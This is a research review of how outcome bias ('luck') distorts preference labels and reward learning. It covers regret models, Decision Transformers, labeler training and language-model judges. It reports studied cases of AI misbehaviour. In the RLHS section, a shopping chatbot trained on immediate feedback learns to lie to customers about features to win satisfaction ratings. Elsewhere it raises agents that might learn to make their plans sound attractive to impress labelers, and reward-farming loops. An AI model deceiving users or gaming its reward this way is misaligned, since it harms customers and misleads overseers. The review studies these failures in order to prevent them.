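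Hejna and colleagues also show that direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method for training language models, is a special case of their method in which each segment is a single step and both segments start from the same state. Luck matters less in this case because, when a person compares two replies to the same question, usually no chance event comes between the reply and the judgment.

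Cho, Ju and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-labeled Preference Learning*, argue that methods like DPO are a poor fit for environments where chance affects the next state. They focus mainly on recordings made by several policies. A segment may turn out badly because of bad luck or a poor policy, and an algorithm that doesn't know which policy produced it can confuse the two. They say that contrastive preference learning makes this mistake because it treats every segment as if an optimal policy had produced it.

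One proposed solution is to record which policy produced each segment and define regret using what that policy would go on to earn, instead of what an optimal policy would earn. This should help an algorithm distinguish poor play from bad luck, but it can't correct for labelers who reward luck. If one policy produced both a safe crossing and a crash, the two clips have the same policy label, and the labeler's preference for the safe one remains in the data.

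Researchers still use the regret assumption, for example in *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025), which builds on contrastive preference learning.

### Regret labels mistaken for rewards

The opposite mistake usually does less harm. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, studied the case where labels follow regret but the algorithm assumes they follow partial return. The algorithm learns each action's regret with the sign reversed and treats it as a reward. In the robot example, waiting gets a reward of 0 and crossing gets −4.05, so the robot still waits.

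This works in general if the algorithm learns the numbers exactly. The best action in every state has a reward of 0 and all others have negative rewards, so an agent can reach the highest possible total, 0, only by taking the best action every time. Learning can also be faster, because each reward immediately shows whether the action was a mistake. In simulated tests by Knox and colleagues, a standard learning algorithm needed less experience with these rewards than with the true ones.

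Estimation errors can teach the agent the wrong behaviour, because comparisons between segments of equal length don't fix the best action's score at exactly 0. Suppose errors give a vehicle a total of +0.1 for driving in a loop back to the same square. It can then collect unlimited reward by circling forever, so it will never finish its delivery. If every loop has a negative total, the agent will instead try to end the task, even when it would do better to continue.

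Knox and colleagues checked this explanation in 1,080 runs across 90 small grid worlds. They compared agents that treated the learned numbers as rewards with agents that simply took the highest-scoring action in each state. The two performed differently in only 75 runs, and in 73 of those the loop totals predicted which would do better. They also added segments that continued after the task had ended, with zero reward for the extra steps. This brought the best actions' scores closer to 0 but did not fully solve the problem.

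The paper concludes that the mistake is "not ruinous" on average, but that it often makes agents seek or avoid the end of a task for no good reason. The tests used simulated labelers who judged by regret, so they don't show that the algorithm would be safe with labelers who reward luck.

Treating a preference based on results as a judgment about regret can teach an agent the wrong behaviour even when luck plays no part. Marklund and Van Roy describe an agent in a good state that can stay there for a tiny penalty or move to a bad state without one. The agent loses 1 point for every step it spends in the bad state. A labeler who compares single steps by partial return slightly prefers moving, because the clip ends before those losses begin. An algorithm that treats this preference as a judgment about regret therefore trains the agent to leave the good state.

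### Agents that copy lucky runs

Agents can learn to rely on luck without any human labels. A Decision Transformer, introduced in 2021, learns from recordings to predict which action an agent took, given the agent's state and the total reward the agent went on to collect. To get good behaviour, the user specifies a high reward, and the model predicts what an agent about to collect it would do.

*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) shows why this fails when chance matters. In the robot example, only a successful crossing gains a point, so a model asked for 1 point would cross every time.

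In one example, an agent has three actions, which appear equally often in the recordings. The first always gives a reward of 1. The second gives 1 half the time and a large loss the other half, for an average of −2.5. The third is also a gamble, but never gives exactly 1. Of the runs that earned 1, a third took the second action. A model asked for a reward of 1 therefore takes that action a third of the time, and its average reward is −2.5 × 1/3 + 1 × 2/3 = −0.17. More recordings don't help, because the failed gambles are never among the runs that earned 1.

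Paster and colleagues prove that such a model can reliably achieve a requested result only if knowing the result reveals nothing extra about how chance events turned out. They group runs by what the agent did, not by how lucky it was, and the model learns from each group's average reward. The table shows the best average performance on three tasks, where 1 is the maximum.

| Task | Asking for a total reward | Asking for a group's average reward |
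|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four against an opponent that plays partly by chance | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| The puzzle game 2048 | 0.57 | 0.81 |

They explain that standard tests had hidden the problem because most of them, including Atari games and simulated walking, involve little or no chance. The tests of contrastive preference learning with human labels also used simulated walking and hopping, so they reveal little about how it handles luck.

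The limitation still applies. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), these methods are sure to find the best policy when the environment is nearly deterministic, the recordings include expert behaviour, and each total reward corresponds to a single best action. *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (2025) develops the theory of when methods in this family converge and remain stable.

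Grouping runs works because the recordings include numerical rewards. A group of crossings at the blind corner would average −4.05, which is clearly worse than waiting. If the recordings came only with labelers' choices, we could calculate the group's 95% share of wins but not its average reward.

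## What reduces the weight of outcomes, and what that costs

The simplest remedy is to tell labelers to judge the decision and ignore how it turned out, but this probably won't do much by itself. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, the few participants who already thought outcomes shouldn't count still gave higher ratings when the operation succeeded. An instruction might persuade more people that outcomes shouldn't count, but that belief isn't enough to remove the bias. A reminder just before each rating might work better, though the study didn't test one.

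Rewording the question is a milder way to instruct labellers. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested this in the driving game without tunnels, with nine people per group. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved answers towards partial return (p < 0.05). Asking about better decision-making moved them only slightly towards regret, and that shift could easily be chance, as could the one in the version with tunnels. Of the 22 people recruited for the decision-making question, 13 failed the checks on understanding and attention, leaving nine.

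Brownback and Kuhn tried letting employers avoid information about luck, which was a die roll, and having outsiders judge instead. Neither worked, because most employers looked at the roll when it was free and the outsiders also punished bad luck.

### Drawing attention to intentions and outside causes

Savani and King (2015), in *Perceiving outcomes as determined by external forces*, start from the idea that people underestimate how much outside forces determine results. In their first experiment, people who thought of a person's dealings with the environment as events showed less outcome bias when judging a medical decision than people who thought of them as actions or choices. In two more experiments, one on risky decisions and one on ethics, people who recalled past events showed less bias than people who recalled past actions or choices.

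A designer could borrow this by describing the tunnel as something that happens to a vehicle, but labelers might then excuse bad driving as well as bad luck. A smaller gap between ratings of lucky and unlucky cases doesn't show that people have become better at recognising good decisions, because someone who rated everything the same would have no gap. A test would need to include pairs in which one vehicle drives worse, to check that labelers still notice.

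Sezer and colleagues found that people gave more weight to outcomes when they compared a fair person with a selfish one. Labelers also judge two cases together. In the last experiment, making the intentions more prominent before people learned the outcomes helped them overcome this bias.

A labeler could see a vehicle's planned route and the odds at the tunnel before watching the clip. This information would stand in for fair or selfish intentions, which a vehicle doesn't have, but we can only guess whether it would work as well. An agent that describes its own plans could also learn to impress labelers by making the plans sound attractive.

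### Judging before the result is known

Someone who rates a decision before learning the result can't be swayed by it. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) describes experiments in which people rate a decision, learn the outcome and then rate the decision again. The probabilities stay the same, so researchers can attribute any change in the ratings to the outcome. They use this design to measure outcome bias, but someone collecting labels could avoid this bias by keeping only the first rating.

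The first rating isn't necessarily a good one, though. The employers in Brownback and Kuhn's study may have paid more attention to effort before they saw the roll, but they also knew the odds exactly.

With recordings, a designer could stop each clip just before chance decides the result. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues didn't test this, but we can calculate what it would do to the scores. Suppose the clip ends when the vehicle has disappeared into the tunnel and paid 1 point for the move. From there it will earn 49, 46 or −50 points with equal chances, an average of 15. The square where it started was worth 20, so:

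change in expected return = −1 + 15 − 20 = −6

The regret is 6, so the two scores now agree. A labeler who cares only about how well off the vehicle is at the end of the clip would give the same answer as one who cares only about the choice it made. The algorithm still has to use one of these scores, because partial return would be −1 both for entering the tunnel and for driving one square along the road.

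The drawback of clips that stop at the entrance is that labelers need to know the odds. The labeler described earlier thinks the sheep's rate of appearing is equally likely to be one in three or one in ten, and so expects about 25 points from the tunnel on average and prefers it to the road. If the true rate is one in three, every label is wrong, and these clips will never correct the mistake. Seeing one vehicle hit the sheep would lower the labeler's estimate to about 19 points, just enough to make the road look better.

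A designer could avoid this by letting labelers watch many complete trips during practice and cutting short only the clips they label. Labelers would then learn the odds from the practice trips without seeing the results of the clips they judge. This works for a tunnel, where chance acts at one known moment. It's much harder for a robot whose grip may slip a little at every step, because there is no good place to stop the recording.

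Another proposal is to show the labeler several results of the same action. Suppose the labeler compares the average score of a few random trips through the tunnel with the road's 20 points. The tunnel scores higher 67% of the time with one trip, 44% with two and 30% with three. With four trips the figure rises to 59%, because three good exits and one sheep average about 22 points. A small random sample is therefore unreliable. Showing each exit once would work better, since the three results average 14 points, which is below the road's 20.

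For the delivery robot at the blind corner, a fair display would show 19 safe crossings and one crash. Making it requires a simulator or good records of how often crashes happen. The labeler also has to weigh 19 small gains against one large loss, and people may do this badly. If the designer already knows the odds, it may be easier to ask people how bad a crash is and have a computer calculate the average.

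### Showing labelers the regret, or teaching them to work it out

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried showing labelers the number they were supposed to use. In the driving game without tunnels, 124 people compared segments and said which showed better behaviour. For each segment, 43 of them saw the best possible score from its start, the best score still possible after its moves, and the difference between the two, which was labelled "opportunity cost" and equals regret in this game. Another 39 saw each segment's score so far (its partial return), and 42 saw no numbers. The researchers didn't tell anyone to use the numbers.

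Both displays moved people's choices towards the number on the screen (p < 0.01 in each case). At nearly every dataset size, the algorithm also learned near-optimal driving more often from these labels than from those of people who saw no numbers. The groups compared different pairs of segments, which may account for some of the difference.

This remedy is impractical because calculating regret requires the reward function, which the labels are supposed to reveal. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept.

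The next experiment taught two groups to calculate a score themselves. Thirty people, in three groups of ten, labelled the same 500 pairs. The first group learned to calculate the "biggest possible final score", which is the points collected so far plus the most the vehicle could still earn. Ranking two segments by this score is the same as ranking them by regret when both start on the same square and nothing happens by chance. The second group learned to use the score so far, and the third learned the game but no rule for comparing segments.

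In the lessons, people learned to calculate the score, practised on six pairs, studied a worked example and practised on six more with feedback. They then heard about mistakes to avoid, such as choosing the path that merely had the higher score so far, and practised on another six. The final question asked directly for the score they had learned. Their answers followed the taught rule much more closely than the untrained group's did (p < 0.01 for both rules).

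Training people to judge by regret also helped the algorithm learn to drive well, but training them to judge by partial return led to comparatively poor results. This is probably because, as described earlier, comparisons of partial return often don't contain enough information for the algorithm to work out whether each move should gain or lose points, even when people apply the rule consistently.

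People also seemed to like the regret rule better. When asked how often they had agreed with the rule, on a scale from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed), the regret group averaged 6.3 and the partial-return group 4.2. Each group had only ten people, and the question began by reminding them what they had been told, so the exact numbers don't mean much. But the gap is large, and a later experiment found a similar one (6.6 against 4.8).

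These results don't show that people want to ignore luck, because the regret group learned a shortcut that equals regret only when nothing happens by chance. In the tunnel game, the vehicle that comes out beside the marker can finish with at most 48 points, and the one that hits the sheep with at most −51. Someone who had learned the shortcut perfectly would therefore reward luck in full. The display has the same flaw, since it would give the lucky vehicle an opportunity cost of −28 and the unlucky one 71, although both made the same 6-point mistake.

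A lesson that taught people to ignore luck would have to use the average result of entering the tunnel. The labeler would compare 14 with 20 regardless of which exit the vehicle came out of. That is harder to calculate than the shortcut, which was already tiring.

### Whether the training carries over to a new task

In practice, a designer would have to train people on a game with known scores and then ask them about a task whose rewards nobody has written down. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested this with a second game, in which a spaceship tries to reach Earth. Players lost 5 points for an ordinary move and 15 for a move through an asteroid field, and gained 3 for a gold nugget. People learned one of the two rules in the driving game, then learned how the space game worked and compared segments of it.

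Training in partial return carried over (p < 0.01), but training in regret didn't. The regret group's answers fitted regret slightly worse than the untrained group's, but the difference wasn't significant.

The researchers suspect fatigue. On seven-point scales, the regret group reported significantly more difficulty staying focused than the partial-return group (2.4 against 1.2) and rated themselves significantly worse at working out their score (4.6 against 6.0). In the first training experiment, where people had only one game to learn, answers to these questions did not differ significantly between groups.

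There was also less room for improvement with regret, because untrained people's answers in the space game already fitted regret better than the partial-return group's answers fitted partial return after training. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest teaching people to judge regret by intuition instead of arithmetic, but leave this for future work.

The algorithm still learned near-optimal behaviour more often from the regret group's labels than from the untrained group's. The training may have improved the labels in some way that the average fit doesn't capture. Each group had only ten people, so the difference could also be due to who happened to take part.

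Training requires money as well as attention. People who learned a rule took about twice as long as people who didn't, so the researchers paid them $7.50 instead of $3.75. That is cheap for one session, but the cost adds up if every new task needs its own training.

A designer could instead leave labelers alone and change the formula, for example by giving luck the weight λ that labelers seem to give it. The formula would then account for their preference for lucky segments, so the algorithm would not treat it as a judgment about the agent's choices. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues give two reasons for changing people's answers rather than relying only on a better formula. People differ, so any one formula will fit some of them badly, and even a perfect description of how people choose might be hard for an algorithm to use. The algorithm also needs a good estimate of the odds to determine what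 counts as luck.

### The case for showing people the consequences

Other researchers want labelers to see more of the results. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that people who judge an AI system's advice before they know its consequences will reward advice that merely looks good.

Their main example is a shopping chatbot. A customer wants a television with 8K resolution, but only the chatbot can see which models have it. If nothing in stock has 8K, an honest chatbot says so, and the customer buys nothing. A dishonest one claims that a television has it, and the customer leaves satisfied but is disappointed later.

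The argument depends on whose beliefs the feedback uses. Suppose a suitable purchase is worth 1 to the customer, an unsuitable one −1, and buying nothing 0. If the false claim makes the customer 95% sure that the television is suitable, the purchase seems to be worth 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90, so immediate feedback rates the lie 0.90 above the honest answer. Once the television arrives, the customer learns that the purchase is worth −1, and feedback then rates the honest answer 1 above the lie.

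As a remedy, Liang and colleagues simulate what the customer would do and what would happen next, and collect feedback only after showing the result. The simulation may contain errors, but it can compute the state of the world without using what the chatbot told the customer, so the chatbot has no incentive to distort the simulation.

They tested this with small open models as chatbots and a larger one, Llama-3.1-70B, as both simulator and judge. The judge produced 11,000 labels for each kind of advice by comparing pairs of conversations. When the judge gave feedback immediately, satisfaction rose during training while the real benefit to simulated customers fell below zero. When it saw what happened after the purchase before giving feedback, both rose, and the real benefit ended above zero. The results were similar for restaurant recommendations and advice on courses. In an online study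 with real people, chatbots trained with simulated hindsight also produced better results and left users more satisfied.

This is good evidence that hiding consequences can be harmful, but it doesn't show that judging by luck is harmless. The customer's disappointment wasn't bad luck, because the chatbot knew that the television lacked 8K and the customer didn't. In Baron and Hershey's terms, this was actor information, so the bad result is a fair reason to mark the advice down.

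The tunnel is different because the vehicle had no information about which exit was coming. So whether to show a result depends on what it would reveal. If the result depends on information the agent had or could have checked, labellers should see it, especially when the agent can influence their expectations. If the result depends on chance and labellers already know the odds, it doesn't help them judge the choice and should stay hidden. If they don't know the odds, they should learn them from many results, preferably before they start labelling.

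Many real cases mix hidden facts with chance. Some product listings in Liang and colleagues' simulation didn't specify a feature, and the chatbot had no other information about it. An honest chatbot might say that a television probably has 8K resolution and turn out to be wrong. A judge who saw only that result might mark down a good recommendation.

Simulation offers a way around this because it can produce many possible results for the same advice. Liang and colleagues define their target as an average over the simulator's distribution of results. But if each judge sees only one result for each piece of advice and picks the better of two, rare disasters will still get too little weight, for the same reason that the delivery robot learned to cross at the blind corner. Judges would need to see a fair spread of results or give numerical ratings that the algorithm can average.

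When simulation isn't possible, a designer could ask the labeler for two ratings, one before seeing the result and one after. If the second rating is much lower, the agent may have hidden something, or the labeler may just be reacting to bad luck. Someone could check which before the algorithm uses either rating.

### Whether language models would do better

Language models already replace human labelers in some projects, including Liang and colleagues' experiments. Fatigue doesn't affect them, and a designer can give them the odds in writing. But they were trained on text written by people, so they may reproduce people's habits of judgment.

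*Lessons from Luck* tested something close to this in October 2026. Some AI agents write themselves a lesson after each run and read it before the next one. If a good decision fails by chance, the agent may write a lesson that discourages repeating it. Each of the study's 256 artificial worlds had a better tool, which had worked in 80% to 93% of past runs, and a worse one, which had worked in 50% to 70%.

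A model first read about a run and wrote a lesson from it. A fresh session of the same model then saw both tools' records, the result of the previous run and one note, and chose a tool for the next run. Across 11 models, this produced about 90,000 answers.

After the better tool had failed by chance, models that read a lesson drawn from that failure picked the worse tool 11.6% of the time. Models that knew about the same failure but read an irrelevant note picked it only 0.4% of the time. When the previous run had succeeded, models that read the same lesson picked it just 0.2% of the time. The lesson therefore caused most of the wrong choices, but only when models were also told that the better tool had failed.

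Not all of these choices were clear mistakes. In half of the worlds, the record stated that failures were independent one-off events, and the lesson raised the rate of bad choices by about 4 percentage points, after allowing for how models responded to the result without it. In the other half, it raised the rate by about 18 points, but a reader could reasonably have suspected that the tool was temporarily broken. The lesson gave the reader no new evidence.

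Good luck had almost no effect. After the worse tool had succeeded, models with the lesson picked it 0.4% of the time, compared with 0.3% for those with an irrelevant note. The instructions for writing lessons may partly explain why bad luck had a larger effect. After a failure, the model had to work out why the run had failed and how to prevent it, which implies that something needed to change. Asking labelers which of two identical choices is better has a similar flaw, because it implies that one of them is.

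The study tested two changes to the instructions. Adding a three-sentence note telling the model to judge the decision by what was known beforehand lowered the rate of bad choices from 11.6% to 7.5%. The other change lowered the rate to 3.1%. It used the same neutral instruction after successes and failures, and invited the model to say so if nothing needed to change. Because this second change had two parts, we can't tell which of them helped.

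The models behind these averages differed widely. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never picked the worse tool after a run with the better one, whether they read the original kind of lesson or an irrelevant note. The table shows how often the six most affected models picked the worse tool after a chance failure.

| Model | Original lesson | Lesson written with the neutral instruction | Lesson written with the decision-quality note | Irrelevant note |
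|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 39.1% | 6.6% | 33.1% | 4.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.7% | 3.1% | 16.0% | 0.0% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.9% | 15.2% | 18.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.5% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 12.5% | 0.4% | 10.5% | 0.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 10.5% | 6.3% | 2.0% | 0.0% |

The note on decision quality eliminated the problem for Gemini 3.8 Flash but had no effect on Mistral Large 4, so a designer would have to test the model they planned to use.

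These remedies may also have a drawback that the study couldn't detect, because every failure in it was a temporary error that revealed nothing new about the tool. If a tool had really broken, an instruction to disregard a single outcome might have kept the agent using it for too long. The neutral instruction carries the same risk, because it makes it easy for the model to change nothing.

*Lessons from Luck* tested written lessons and the choices that followed, but no model compared two recordings or rated a decision. The models could also see each tool's success rate, whereas a model labelling a video would have to work out the odds itself. The 0.4% figure is an encouraging sign of what models can do with a clear record, but it may not predict how they would judge the two vehicles.

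Research on hindsight is less encouraging. According to *Lessons from Luck*, Almeida and colleagues (2024) repeated a study of how hindsight affects judgments of legal responsibility and found much larger effects in language models than in people. Matsuura and colleagues (2026) found that models' judgments of medical cases shifted when the models were given the patient's complete timeline, including later events. A model that is shown a segment through to its end may therefore overestimate how predictable the ending was.

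A strong hindsight effect doesn't prove that a model also has a strong outcome bias. Blank, Diedenhofen and Musch found in *Looking back on the London Olympics* that the two effects were independent when people evaluated a decision. The results for models are also mixed, since GPT-4.1-mini showed no significant outcome effect when it imitated people judging the bypass operation.

A language-model judge could pass common tests for bias and still reward luck. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) describes tests for biases such as favouring long answers or siding with the majority. Koo and colleagues (2024), whom it cites, looked for six biases and found signs of bias in about 40% of comparisons.

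Testing a model for outcome bias should be easier than testing a person. A person who has seen the vehicle hit the sheep can't forget it, but a designer can show the model the same clip without the ending in a fresh session. Repeating the test with each ending, in a new session each time, would show how much the ending changes the model's answer. For final labels, the designer could leave the ending out.
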